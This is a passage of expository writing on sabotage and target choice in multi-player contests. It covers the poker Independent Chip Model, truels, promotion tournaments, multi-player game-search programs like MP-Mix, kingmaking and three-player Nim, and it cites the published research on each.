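But the formula comes from comparing small changes, and in a large field a big change can be far more profitable. With a hundred contestants and a prize of 100, each contestant in the symmetric solution spends 0.99 on effort and wins one time in a hundred. A little sabotage returns slightly less than it costs. A contestant who instead spent 20 on effort and 19 on sabotage would cut every rival's performance to a twentieth, win about 80 per cent of the time, and be about 41 ahead on average after subtracting the 39 spent. The symmetric solution is therefore not stable in this case. Participants in Stäbler's experiment also sabotaged more than the formula predicts in groups of three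 to five.

If the same contestant had to pay to sabotage each rival separately, the sabotage alone would cost 99 × 19 = 1,881, nearly nineteen times the prize. Konrad's conclusion therefore applies to targeted sabotage and is little reassurance where a single act can disrupt the whole field.

### A fight in a poker tournament

In tournament poker, one can estimate how much a bystander gains when other players fight. Players who lose all their chips are out, and their prizes depend on when that happens. The Independent Chip Model (ICM), a standard way of converting chips into expected prize money, assumes that a player's chance of coming first equals their share of all the chips. To find the chance of coming second behind a particular winner, one removes the winner's chips and recalculates the shares, then repeats the process for lower places.

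Suppose three players have equal stacks and the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. Each player can expect 33.33. Ana and Ben now bet all their chips against each other at even odds, while Cleo stays out. The loser finishes third and gets 20. The winner holds two-thirds of the chips, so he or she can expect 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 = 43.33. Cleo is now certain of at least second place and can expect 36.67.

| Prizes | Each player before | Winner of the fight | Loser | Fighter's average | Bystander |
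|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 33.33 | 43.33 | 20 | 31.67 | 36.67 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 33.33 | 66.67 | 0 | 33.33 | 33.33 |

The fight lowers Ana's and Ben's expected rewards by 1.67 each and raises Cleo's by 3.33, although she does nothing. A fighter would need to win 57 per cent of the time to break even. If only first place earns a reward, an even fight doesn't change anyone's expected reward.

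*The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (Gilbert, 2009) splits the prizes into separate contests, which shows where the loss comes from. Prizes of 50, 30 and 20 are equivalent to 20 for everyone, another 10 for each of the top two, and a further 20 for the winner. The fight does not affect the 20 that everyone receives or anyone's average chance of the winner's 20. Before the fight, each player has a two-thirds chance of the 10 for finishing in the top two. The fight makes Cleo certain of that 10 and gives Ana and Ben only an even chance each, so it is unattractive to them because the prizes reward not coming last.

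Gilbert proves that under ICM, any even bet between two players lowers the expected prize of both and raises that of every player who stays out, unless all places below first pay the same. There are rare exceptions when three or more players are in the bet. In Gilbert's example, four players compete for three equal prizes, and one with 140 chips bets 16 against two players who have 10 each. The fourth player, who has 50 chips and stays out, sees their expected prize fall slightly because the bet improves the chances of the two players most likely to miss out on a prize.

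ICM is only an approximation. *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* (Diaconis and Ethier, 2020) compares it with a game in which random pairs of players bet one chip at a time on a fair coin. If one of three players holds all but two of the chips, ICM greatly overstates that player's chance of going out first. The example with Ana, Ben and Cleo does not depend on this approximation. The three players are in identical positions before the fight, and only two are left afterwards. With two players, each player's chance of winning a fair game is exactly their fraction of the chips.

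Poker also shows that the attacker's share of the victim's loss depends on what happens to the victim's resources. When Ana eliminates Ben with prizes of 50, 30 and 20, Ben loses 13.33, of which Ana gets 10, or three-quarters, and Cleo gets 3.33. If Ben's chips vanished instead, Ana and Cleo would have equal stacks and would each gain 6.67, or half of Ben's loss. With a single prize, Ana would gain all of Ben's loss by capturing his chips but half of it by destroying them. An attacker who can seize the victim's resources therefore has a stronger incentive to attack than one who can only destroy them.

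A player who wants to avoid fights can still be aggressive. Will Ma, in a poker course at MIT, advises players at the final table to go all in more often when they act first, but to accept other players' all-in bets less often. Each player knows that the others have a lot to lose from a fight, so a threat may be profitable even when carrying it out would not be. Once only two players are left, neither can wait for someone else to be eliminated, and Ma notes that the effect of unequal prizes then disappears.

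### Getting ahead of the average

The factor 1/(n − 1) also appears when people or animals care about how they do relative to others. Suppose a player wants to maximise their own payoff minus the average payoff of the n − 1 rivals. If the player gives up c to make one rival lose L, and nobody gains any resources, the player's payoff falls by c and the rivals' average falls by L/(n − 1). The attack is worthwhile if L/(n − 1) is greater than c, the same condition as in a symmetric constant-sum contest.

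In a game that already has a fixed total T, the new aim makes no difference. If a player's reward is u, the rivals average (T − u)/(n − 1), and the difference is

u − (T − u)/(n − 1) = (n·u − T)/(n − 1).

When all the players' rewards add up to a fixed total, the difference between one player's reward and the average of its rivals' rewards rises and falls only with that player's own reward. With graded placement for four players, the total is zero and the difference is always 4/3 of the player's own reward. A player who maximises this difference will therefore choose exactly the same attacks as one who maximises the placement reward.

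For a player who earns coins, switching from own score to relative score creates an incentive to destroy rivals' coins. Destroying three coins that Dan has already collected gains Cleo nothing under own score, but in a four-player game scored relative to the rivals' average, it raises her score by one coin because it lowers that average by one.

Biologists use the same comparison to explain spite, which means harming another while also harming oneself. Unlike nastiness, spite in this sense describes effects, not motives. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a population has adopted it, a rare mutant with a different strategy cannot spread. John Maynard Smith's standard version assumes an infinite population, where a mutant that harms one neighbour has no effect on the population average. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer,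 1988) extended the idea to finite populations.

In a finite population, a mutant can spread by harming itself if it harms the others more. As in contests, the advantage from harming one rival shrinks as the population grows, but the advantage from harming all of them does not. If a mutant gives up 1 unit of food to destroy 15 units belonging to one neighbour in a population of 11, the average of the other ten falls by 1.5, so the mutant comes out ahead by 0.5. In a population of 101, the average falls by only 0.15, and the mutant falls behind by 0.85. If it could destroy 15 units belonging to every neighbour by giving up the same 1 unit, it would come out ahead by 14 in either population.

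### The added player and harm to outsiders

Adding a dummy player can make any game constant-sum, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. If the dummy's payoff is minus the sum of everyone else's, the enlarged game is zero-sum, but the real players' options and incentives stay the same.

In the promotion contest where Ana and Ben can sabotage each other, both expect 48 if neither does, so the added player's payoff is −96. If only Ana sabotages, she gets 49 and Ben gets 46, which leaves −95 for the added player. Ben loses 2, Ana gains 1 after subtracting the cost of the sabotage, and the added player gains 1. The added player's gain equals that cost, which no real person receives. Adding such a player makes any game zero-sum, even if its real players have every reason to cooperate.

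The added player also helps work out what contestants could gain from outsiders. If four people earn coins, they can all become richer at an outsider's expense, and the added player's payoff falls accordingly. With graded placement and no ties, the added player always gets zero, so the contestants as a group cannot earn more, whatever happens to the rest of the world.

An individual contestant can still gain by changing the order. But if Cleo's car injures a spectator without changing anyone's finishing position, all four rewards stay the same. The spectator's loss may be enormous, but Cleo bears none of it. No other contestant benefits from the injury either, whereas Ben benefits when Cleo's attack on Ana puts him in first place.

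Sabotage in a contest can also harm people outside it. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe William Baumol's example of a firm that sabotages a competitor's research in a race to innovate. This reduces the competitor's profit and may deprive the public of the innovation.

Contestants may also harm outsiders on purpose if that changes the ranking. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention political parties that use violence to keep their opponents' supporters from voting, which lowers the opponents' vote totals. In an election with several parties, the attacker again shares the benefit with every other party that the weakened opponent might have beaten.

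## Which rival is worth attacking?

When an attacker can choose among several rivals, the best target depends on who will be left after the attack and whom they will attack next. The simplest game that poses this problem is the truel, a duel among three people. Martin Shubik gave it that name in the 1960s, but Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* traces the game to an older collection of mathematical puzzles.

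### A duel among three

In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott work through an ordinary truel (a three-person duel) before turning to a quantum one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns to fire, in that order, until only one of them is alive. Ana hits her target a third of the time, Ben two-thirds of the time, and Cleo always. They have unlimited ammunition and may fire into the air.

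Cleo is certain to eliminate someone if she gets a turn. She prefers to shoot Ben, because his return shot would kill her two-thirds of the time and Ana's only a third. Ben therefore has to fire at Cleo first, because she will shoot him if he fires at anything else.

Ana's choice is less obvious. If she hits Ben, Cleo shoots her. If she hits Cleo, Ben fires next, and Ana survives the resulting duel only one time in seven. If she hits nobody, Ben fires at Cleo, one of those two is dead by Ana's next turn, and Ana has the first shot at the other. She wins that duel with probability 3/7 against Ben and 1/3 against Cleo, so her chance of survival is

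2/3 · 3/7 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 25/63.

| Ana's first shot | Ana survives | Ben survives | Cleo survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 25/63 (40%) | 24/63 (38%) | 14/63 (22%) |
| At Cleo | 59/189 (31%) | 102/189 (54%) | 28/189 (15%) |
| At Ben | 50/189 (26%) | 48/189 (25%) | 91/189 (48%) |

Ana does best by missing on purpose. She is then the most likely to survive, even though she is the worst shot, and Cleo, who never misses, is the least likely. Hitting Cleo would lower Ana's chance of survival from 40 to 14 per cent and raise Ben's from 38 to 86. The attacker's share is negative here because Ben gains all of the survival chance that Cleo loses and some of Ana's.

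Ana should aim at Cleo rather than miss on purpose if she is more likely to survive after a hit than after a miss. Toral and Amengual give the general condition for this. If Ana hit 20 per cent of the time and Ben 30 per cent, she would survive 32 per cent of the time after hitting Cleo and 28 per cent after missing, so she should try to hit. Ben would shoot too poorly for Ana to rely on him to hit Cleo, and poorly enough that she could risk a duel with him.

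In a three-player duel between perfect shots, whoever kills first becomes the survivor's next target. If the number of rounds is unlimited, nobody wants to shoot, and all three live. In a two-player duel, each player should shoot at the first opportunity.

Ana's advantage in the first example comes partly from the firing order. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral remove this effect by choosing each shooter at random. Their players have accuracies of 100, 80 and 50 per cent. If everyone also picks targets at random, the chances of survival are proportional to accuracy, at about 43, 35 and 22 per cent. But each player does better by aiming at the stronger rival, whatever the others do. When all three do this, their chances become 29, 35 and 36 per cent, the reverse of their order by accuracy.

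These accuracies are not typical, however. When the firing order is random, the best shot is the most likely winner over the largest range of accuracies, and in a league of many different trios the most accurate players win most often. If the worst shot always fires first, players with an accuracy of roughly 55 per cent win most often. The best shot does worse in larger groups, because everyone else aims at the same person. When Amengual and Toral simulated games with four players, the most accurate players typically died first.

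### Why the ablest rival attracts sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler apply similar reasoning to a contest with one prize. Ana wins if her output is higher than every rival's. If Cleo is certain to outperform Ben, Ana only has to beat Cleo. Sabotaging Ben then can't help Ana, so Cleo is the only rival worth sabotaging.

In practice Ben usually has some chance of beating Cleo, so sabotaging him has some value. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, compares this with the value of sabotaging Cleo. Suppose that, given her own luck, Ana has an 80 per cent chance of beating Ben and a 40 per cent chance of beating Cleo, and that destroying one unit of either rival's output raises her chance of beating that rival by two percentage points. Ana has to beat both, so a unit of damage to Cleo raises her chance of winning by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points, while a unit of damage to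 Ben raises it by only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. Damaging the stronger rival is worth more because Ana will probably beat the weaker one anyway.

The two-point effect can differ between the two rivals. Münster proves that the stronger rival is still the better target if the distribution of luck is log-concave, as most common distributions are. In equilibrium, each contestant therefore sabotages a rival with higher expected output at least as much as one with lower expected output.

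This can completely cancel out differences in ability. Suppose that damage is proportional to sabotage, and that the cost of sabotage depends only on the total amount, not on who suffers it. A contestant who sabotages two rivals must then gain equally from sabotaging either, since otherwise it would be better to concentrate on one. The gains are equal only if the two rivals are equally likely to win. So if every contestant sabotages every rival at least a little, they all have the same chance of winning, and the promotion is no better than a random draw at selecting the ablest. Münster notes that such an equilibrium requires abilities not to be too far apart. If they are too far apart, sabotage by the other contestants still tends to narrow the gap between two candidates, but doesn't reverse it.

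Equal chances of winning make the contest unattractive to able people, who may have to work harder than others for the same expected prize. Münster shows that the most able people may stay away. If they do, the firm is certain to promote one of the least able.

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that more able members of an organisation face more attacks. In Münster's model, each attack does the same damage whatever the others do, whereas in Chen's, further sabotage does less damage to a victim who has already suffered a lot. Münster points out that in Chen's model the contestant with the highest expected output does not always suffer most, because attacking someone else may do more damage.

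Some rivals are also attacked because they are easier to harm. Münster finds that these "easy victims" suffer more sabotage and win less often than equally able colleagues. This may help explain why victims of workplace bullying were unusually conscientious and ambitious in some studies, but unassertive and bad at handling conflict in others. The first group may have been dangerous rivals and the second easy to harm, though Münster offers this interpretation without testing it.

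### When a weaker rival is the better target

Contests with several rounds can give contestants other reasons for choosing a target. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) models three players competing over two rounds for a single prize. In each round, a player can take one step forward for free and can also pay a small fee to push one rival back a step. Whoever is ahead after the second round wins, with ties broken at random.

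Everyone steps forward in the last round, so the outcome depends on the positions at the start of that round and on who attacks whom. The table gives an equilibrium for each of six situations.

| Before the last round | Attacks | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|
| All three level | Each player attacks a different rival | 1/3 each |
| Ana one step ahead of Ben and Cleo | Ben and Cleo attack Ana | Ana 0, Ben 1/2, Cleo 1/2 |
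| Ana two steps ahead of Ben and Cleo | Ben and Cleo attack Ana, who attacks one of them | Ana 1/2, Ben 1/4, Cleo 1/4 |
| Ana three or more steps ahead of Ben and Cleo | None | Ana 1 |
| Ana and Ben one step ahead of Cleo | Ana and Ben attack each other, Cleo attacks one of them | Ana 1/4, Ben 1/4, Cleo 1/2 |
| Ana and Ben two or more steps ahead of Cleo | Ana and Ben attack each other | Ana 1/2, Ben 1/2, Cleo 0 |

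Ana does worse with a one-step lead than with no lead, because both rivals attack her and she can't absorb two attacks. A three-step lead puts her out of reach, so her rivals don't pay the fee to attack. The strongest player is therefore a target only while attacks can still change the result.

Players who start level have reason to avoid a small lead. Gürtler and Münster describe a three-player contest with an equilibrium in which nobody steps forward in the first round, even though doing so costs nothing. In another equilibrium, all three step forward, but Gürtler and Münster find it less plausible because it requires the other two not to gang up on a player who moves ahead alone.

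Two favourites may attack an underdog early, as in the fifth row. If Cleo starts the last round one step behind the favourites, Ana and Ben, their attacks on each other make her the most likely winner, but if she starts it two steps behind, she has no chance. Pushing her back in the first round is therefore worth a lot to both favourites, even though she is already in last place. For a prize of 100 and a fee of 5, the paper's formulas imply that each favourite attacks Cleo in the first round about nine times in ten, while Cleo attacks each of them about one time in twelve.

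Knockout contests create another exception, because a contestant may want to influence a match between two others. Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, study four players who value the prize differently and meet in two semifinals and a final. In each match, the player who exerts more effort wins, but both bear the cost of their own effort. In a final of this kind, the finalist who values the prize more can expect a payoff equal to the difference between the two valuations, and the other can expect nothing. (Both also get a small payment for reaching the final.)

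Suppose the prize is worth 100 to Ana, 80 to Ben, 70 to Cleo and 60 to Dan, and the semifinals are Ana against Cleo and Ben against Dan. Ana can expect 20 from a final against Ben but 40 from one against Dan, so she wants Dan to beat Ben. Amegashie and Runkel let players support the weaker contestant in the other semifinal. They find an equilibrium in which only the strongest player does so, giving enough support to make the weakest player the favourite against the second-strongest, but nobody interferes if the draw is different.

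Amegashie and Runkel count this support as indirect sabotage because its purpose is to stop Ben. They compare it to Republican donors giving money to Ralph Nader in the 2004 presidential election, hoping he would take votes from John Kerry. An observer who looked only for direct damage would miss this sabotage and might think Ana was the underdog's ally.

### Programs that choose a target

In these models, the players work out an equilibrium. A program that plays a complicated board game can't do this, and has to choose its moves by looking a few turns ahead. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the positions at the end of the tree for every player. The program also needs an assumption about how its rivals will move, and that assumption determines whom it defends against or attacks. Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus (2009), in *Mixing Search Strategies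 for Multi-Player Games*, compare three rules:

- MaxN assumes that every player, including the program, picks the move that leads to the best score for that player.
- Paranoid assumes that all the rivals work together to lower the program's score, and picks the move that limits the damage.
- Directed Offensive picks the move that leads to the lowest score for one chosen target, and assumes that the rivals pursue their own scores.

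In a two-player zero-sum game, all three are the same rule, because lowering the opponent's score is the same as raising one's own. With three players, they can lead to different moves, as in this example from Zuckerman and colleagues. Ana chooses one of three moves, and Ben then chooses between two results. The numbers are the scores of Ana, Ben and Cleo, in that order.

| Ana's move | Possible results | Ben's choice if he wants a high score | Ben's choice if he wants to hurt Ana |
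|---|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 3, 2) or (7, 2, 1) | (5, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 2) |
| b | (3, 5, 2) or (6, 4, 0) | (3, 5, 2) | (3, 5, 2) |
| c | (6, 4, 0) or (2, 3, 5) | (6, 4, 0) | (2, 3, 5) |

If Ana uses Directed Offensive with Cleo as the target, she plays c, which leaves Cleo with 0. She would also play c under MaxN, because it gives her 6, so she loses no points by attacking Cleo. Under Paranoid she would play a, which guarantees her 5 even if Ben tries to hurt her. She would also play a under Directed Offensive if her target were Ben. That would lower Ben's score from 4 to 3, but Ana would lose a point and Cleo would gain two.

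Zuckerman and colleagues argue that no single rule suits a whole game, and combine the three in an algorithm called MP-Mix. Before each move, MP-Mix scores the position for every player and measures the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the program leads by at least a defensive threshold, it uses Paranoid, since the others have reason to attack it. If another player leads by at least an offensive threshold, it uses Directed Offensive against that player. Otherwise it uses MaxN. When two rivals are close at the top, the program targets neither, because they will probably weaken each other.

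MP-Mix was tested in Hearts, a four-player card game in which players try to avoid penalty points. A tournament ends when someone reaches 100 points, and the player with the fewest points wins. Players can attack a leader by making them take penalty cards. In one experiment, each program played 500 tournaments against three MaxN players.

| Program | When far behind a leader | When far ahead | Tournaments won |
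|---|---|---|---|
| Full MP-Mix | Attacks the leader | Defends | 32% |
| Defence only | Plays for its own score | Defends | 28% |
| MaxN | Plays for its own score | Plays for its own score | 23% |
| Paranoid | Always defends | Always defends | 20% |
| Attack only | Attacks the leader | Plays for its own score | 16% |

An equal share would be 25 per cent, so the attack-only program did much worse than an average player. Zuckerman and colleagues explain that it weakened its own position to hold back the leader, while the other two MaxN players kept improving theirs. Those two received much of the benefit of the attacks without giving up anything to make them.

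This explanation doesn't account for the success of the full mix, which attacked leaders under the same conditions. Adding attacks lowered the share of wins from 23 to 16 per cent for a program that didn't defend, but raised it from 28 to 32 per cent for one that did. Each percentage comes from 500 tournaments and has a standard error of about two points, so the fall is probably real but the rise could easily be due to chance. The Hearts results are good evidence for defending a big lead, but weak evidence for attacking a rival who has one.

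The same caution applies to the most impressive result, from the board game Risk. Each game had two MP-Mix players, two Paranoid players and two MaxN players. With the best defensive threshold, the MP-Mix pair won 43 per cent of the games, against 30 per cent for the Paranoid pair and 27 per cent for the MaxN pair. But Zuckerman and colleagues had set the offensive threshold to infinity in this experiment, so MP-Mix never switched to attacking the leader. They turned attacks on in a second experiment with six different programs. MP-Mix won 27 per cent of those games, ahead of a strong specialist program with 20 per cent and MaxN with 19. There was no defence-only version for comparison, so it's unclear how much the attacks contributed.

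Win rates also reflect how far ahead a program can look. Paranoid can skip more branches of the tree than MaxN, so it often searches deeper in the same time. Nijssen and Winands tested the rules in four other board games in *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*. In four-player Focus with five seconds per move, Paranoid won 29 per cent of games, MaxN won 7 per cent, and a third method, which lets only one opponent reply at a time, won the rest. When they built the same assumptions into Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on simulated games and gains nothing from skipping branches like this, MaxN won 42 per cent and Paranoid 28. Paranoid's success in the first test is therefore not evidence that the rivals were ganging up. Nijssen and Winands think that assumption is often wrong and makes programs too defensive.

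### How often can a player hurt a rival?

MP-Mix had a bigger advantage in Risk than in Hearts. Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that this is because Risk gives players more opportunities to affect each other. They propose a measure called opponent impact, which is the fraction of all positions that are influential. A position is influential if the player to move has an action that lowers some rival's score according to the evaluation function.

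The share of positions in which a player can affect a rival is 0 in bingo, because players can't affect each other's cards. It is 1 in Go Fish, because a player can always ask a rival for a card. Most games have too many positions to check, so Zuckerman and colleagues estimated the share from positions that came up in play. They counted a position if the available moves led to at least two different scores for some rival. The estimate was about 0.35 for Hearts and 0.85 for Risk.

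The figure depends on how many moves ahead the program searches. With a search of one move, it was only 4 per cent in Hearts but already 83 per cent in Risk, where armies can attack any neighbour directly. In Hearts, a player who wants to give points to the leader must have a suitable card and wait for the leader to win a trick. The measure can also change during a game. In backgammon, players can hit each other's exposed pieces until the two sides have passed each other, after which the measure falls to 0.

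Opponent impact measures whether a player can hurt a rival, but not whether the player would benefit from doing so. In the truel, Ana could hit Cleo, but she would be worse off if she did. Zuckerman and colleagues hypothesize that opponent impact determines how well MP-Mix works. Comparing Hearts with Risk can't establish this, because the games differ in many other ways, including hidden cards and the number of players.

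### From the leader to the nearest rival

MP-Mix attacks leaders because it assumes a winner-take-all reward. If second place is worth no more than last, a player who is about to lose risks little by sacrificing position to stop the leader. The separate attack rule also compensates for an evaluation function that measures things like territory or cards rather than the chance of winning. If the scores were accurate expected rewards, MaxN would find the worthwhile attacks by itself.

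Grading rewards by final rank changes which attacks are worthwhile. With rewards of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, a player gets −1 plus 2/3 for each rival who finishes behind them, whichever rivals those are. Damaging a rival is therefore worth 2/3 of the resulting increase in the chance of beating that rival, and this increase is usually largest when the two are close.

Suppose four contestants have expected outputs of 90 (Ana), 55 (Ben), 50 (Cleo) and 30 (Dan). Luck is normally distributed, and the difference in luck between any two of them has a standard deviation of 20. The table shows, in thousandths, how much Cleo's expected reward rises if she destroys one unit of a rival's output.

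| Cleo's target | Winner-take-all (1, 0, 0, 0) | Graded placement (1, 1/3, −1/3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the leader | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Ben, just ahead of Cleo | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| Dan, behind Cleo | 0.0 | 8.1 |

Under winner-take-all, Ana is by far Cleo's best target, because Cleo needs to beat everyone and Ana is the main obstacle. Under graded placement, Ana becomes the worst target, because she will probably finish ahead of Cleo even after some damage. Ben is the best target, and Dan is the second best because he might still overtake Cleo. A program that followed MP-Mix's attack rule here would attack the wrong rival and might lose a place to Ben or Dan.

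Cleo's best attack is also worth about six times as much under graded placement as under winner-take-all, even though the range of rewards is only twice as wide. Under winner-take-all, she has so little chance of winning that sabotage can't gain her much. Graded placement thus gives players in the middle of the field less reason to attack a distant leader, but more reason to attack each other.

The best target ranks even lower when only last place is penalized, as in the single-loser games described by Brandt and colleagues. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao prove that, with three contestants and standard assumptions about luck, a player should then sabotage the weaker opponent. A player needs to beat only one rival to avoid coming last, and the weaker one is easier to keep behind. In the same model, the stronger opponent is the better target when only first place is rewarded. When first place is rewarded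 and last place is penalized, the choice depends on the two prize spreads and the distribution of luck.

An organiser can use this to protect able contestants, though it leaves weaker ones worse off. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao recommend several prizes when a contest is meant to identify the best person, because a single prize can lead to the equal chances of winning that Münster described.

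## What does a player do who can no longer win?

The attacks in the last section all improved the attacker's own chances. Some players, called kingmakers, have no chance left but still decide who wins through their moves. *Player preferences in N-player games* (Edixhoven and Kosters, 2018) formally describes this as a position in which the player to move has no winning move but can choose which of the others will win.

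Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are about to finish a race in that order. Cleo can no longer come first, but she has one shot left, which can move either rival down exactly one place. With three players, graded placement gives 1 for first, 0 for second and −1 for third.

| Cleo's move | Final order | Cleo's reward, winner-take-all | Cleo's reward, graded placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0 | −1 |
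| Hits Ana | Ben, Ana, Cleo | 0 | −1 |
| Hits Ben | Ana, Cleo, Ben | 0 | 0 |

Under graded placement, Cleo hits Ben and takes second place. Under winner-take-all, she gets nothing from any of the three moves, so she is indifferent between them. Many players follow a convention of always stopping the leader, and MP-Mix similarly attacks leaders because it assumes that only first place counts. If Cleo follows the convention, she hits Ana and Ben wins. Under graded placement, she then gets one point less than if she had hit Ben.

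Grading the rewards removes the indifference only while Cleo can still change her own place. If Ben were out of range, she would come last whether or not she hit Ana. Players at the top can be indifferent too. Duncan, in *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions*, calls it "princemaking" when a player who is certain to win decides who comes second.

### When the reward gives no direction

Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen when every action earns the same. If Cleo chooses her three moves with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and each move earns the same reward r, her expected reward is

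r · (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) = r.

Changing the probabilities doesn't change this sum, so the reward cannot push the policy in any direction.

Something else then determines what Cleo does. It may be habit, because a neural network uses the same weights in many situations. If shooting at the leader was rewarded earlier in the race, the network may still do it here. It may be chance, such as the random weights at the start of training. Or it may be a side-term that the designer added to the training objective, commonly an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for keeping the action probabilities close to equal so that the program continues to explore. With nothing to oppose it, this bonus pushes Cleo towards choosing each move a third of the time, and Ben then wins a third of these races. Hughes and colleagues saw an excluded learner play randomly in a game called Gifting.

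A hit on Ana by a program in Cleo's position is therefore no evidence that the reward favours attacks on leaders. The hit still affects what the other programs learn. If Cleo usually shoots at the leader, Ana has a reason to stay behind Ben until the last moment, but if Cleo usually does nothing, Ana can take the lead at any time. This alone could lead two training runs with the same reward to different styles of play.

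Cleo is exactly indifferent only if she has no chance of winning. If hitting Ana gave her a 1 per cent chance, winner-take-all would favour that shot by 0.01, although random variation between races could easily hide such a small difference during training. Designers can keep human players hopeful by concealing information. Film Stories' *The subtleties of kingmaking* suggests hiding the scores until the end or adding bonuses after the match, so that players can't be sure they have lost.

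### Grudges, reputations and friends

People are seldom as indifferent as the winner-take-all column implies. They may want to help a friend or harm someone who wronged them earlier. Loeb (1996) concludes in *Stable Winning Coalitions* that nobody can evaluate a kingmaking position without psychological information about the player who has to choose.

Around 1950, while playing games with John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the rule that a player who can't win should hurt whoever has hurt them most. If Ana expects Cleo to follow this rule, she may leave Cleo alone earlier in the race. The threat is especially credible under winner-take-all, because Cleo loses nothing by taking revenge. Under graded placement, she would have to give up second place to hurt Ana. Duncan doubts that players could enforce the rule, since it is often unclear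 who did the most damage.

Players who meet again also have a reputation to consider. *How to Play Diplomacy* (2018) mentions players who stay loyal to an ally in one game so that people will trust them in later ones. If Cleo will race the same players again, her shot may help her in those races even though it can't improve her result in this one.

Economists describe preferences over who wins as identity-dependent externalities, meaning effects on the losers that depend on the winner's identity. Most contest models leave them out. Boosey and Brown, in *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests*, add them to a contest in which each player's chance of winning equals their share of total investment. If player i invests x_i, the expected payoff is

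P_i · V − x_i + α · V · Σ_j g_ij · P_j,

where V is the prize and P_j is the chance that player j wins. The number g_ij is positive if i benefits when j wins, negative if i suffers, and zero if it makes no difference, while α sets the strength of these effects. For a kingmaker, P_i is zero and, if the move is free, only the last term remains. Even a very slight preference for Ana over Ben is then enough to settle Cleo's choice.

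In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown tested the model with 330 students in groups of six. In each round, a student could invest up to 800 tokens for a chance to win 500. Some students were linked. If one of them won, everyone linked to the winner lost 400 tokens, gained 400 or was unaffected, depending on the condition. The table gives average investment, with the model's prediction in brackets.

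| Links | Linked losers lose 400 | No effect | Linked losers gain 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | 180 (125) | 123 (69) | 54 (14) |
| Star: the central player | 256 (207) | 161 (69) | 72 (0) |
| Star: the five outer players | 179 (74) | 143 (69) | 126 (80) |

The first row shows only the effect of higher or lower stakes, because when everyone is linked, a loser gets the same payoff whoever wins. A winner gets 900, 500 or 100 tokens more than a loser. In the star, the winner's identity matters because a win by the central player affects all five others, while a win by an outer player affects only the centre. When the effect was harmful, the outer players invested far more than predicted. Boosey and Brown suggest that these players may have wanted to spare each other the loss.

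That motive can explain only part of the excess. The outer players exceeded the prediction by 105 tokens when a win by the centre would hurt them, and by 74 when it would not. Many participants seem to enjoy winning itself, since those who invested more in a separate contest for a prize of zero tokens also tended to invest more in the main ones. Everyone in the experiment could also still win, and the rules gave them a financial reason to care who did. The results therefore show how people act when they care who wins, but not how often a real kingmaker cares.

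### Removing the ambiguity by rule

Mathematicians who study games without chance or hidden information have to assume what a kingmaker wants before psychologists have settled the question. Nowakowski, Santos and Silva (2020), in *Three-player NIM with podium rule*, say that anyone who analyses a three-player game must first decide what a player who can no longer win will do.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Propp (1998), in *Three-player impartial games*, gives a small example of kingmaking with two heaps, one of one counter and one of two. Suppose Cleo moves first, then Ana, then Ben. If Cleo removes either heap, Ana takes the other and wins. If Cleo takes one counter from the heap of two, Ana and Ben take one each, and Ben wins.

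Li (1978), in *N-person Nim and n-person Moore's Games*, removes the ambiguity by ranking every player. The last player to move comes first, the player who moved just before comes second, and so on. Each player tries to finish as high as possible, so Cleo now removes a whole heap to come second behind Ana instead of last behind Ben and Ana.

With this rule, three-player Nim can be solved by writing each heap size in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move will come last exactly when every count is divisible by three. Heaps of 3, 3, 2 and 1 are such a position, because their binary forms 11, 11, 10 and 01 have three ones in each column. For n players, the counts must be divisible by n, which for n = 2 is the classical solution of ordinary Nim.

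But the solution depends on the ranking. If second and third place were swapped, Cleo would prefer to let Ben win. Li acknowledges that other rankings would also give every game a definite outcome. He chose this one partly because it allows simple solutions.

*An Extension of the Normal Play Convention to N-player Combinatorial Games* (2019) instead uses a single-loser rule, under which a player who can't move loses and the other two win equally. Cleo can then make herself safe by taking the heap of two, which leaves one counter for Ana and none for Ben. If she took the heap of one by mistake, Ana could take both remaining counters and make Ben lose, or take one and make Cleo lose. Ana would win either way, so under this rule a player who is already safe can be indifferent between her moves.

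Propp assumes nothing about the other players' preferences and asks only whether one player can win against the combined efforts of the other two. Usually that player cannot. Loeb cites Propp's proof that no player can force a win in three-player Nim if the position contains two heaps of two, whatever other heaps there are. Propp objects to Li's approach because it relies on opponents playing perfectly. In a two-player game, a strategy that beats a perfect opponent beats any opponent, but with three players, a single mistake by one opponent can let the other win.

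Game designers can write rules that take the choice away from the kingmaker. Under the Stop-Next rule, which Duncan describes, a player who can stop the next player from winning immediately must do so. This can conflict with a reward for final rank. In an endgame from Alaric, a three-player territory game, White could finish second by letting Red win. Stop-Next forces White to block Red. Black then captures the whole board, and White ties with Red on zero. Duncan therefore proposes an exception for some cases in which blocking would worsen the player's own rank.

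### What Diplomacy scoring rewards

Diplomacy, a board game by Allan Calhamer, is played under different reward schemes. Seven players negotiate and fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who holds 18 wins outright, which is called a solo. Otherwise, the survivors can agree to a draw. Tournament organisers disagree about how to score draws.

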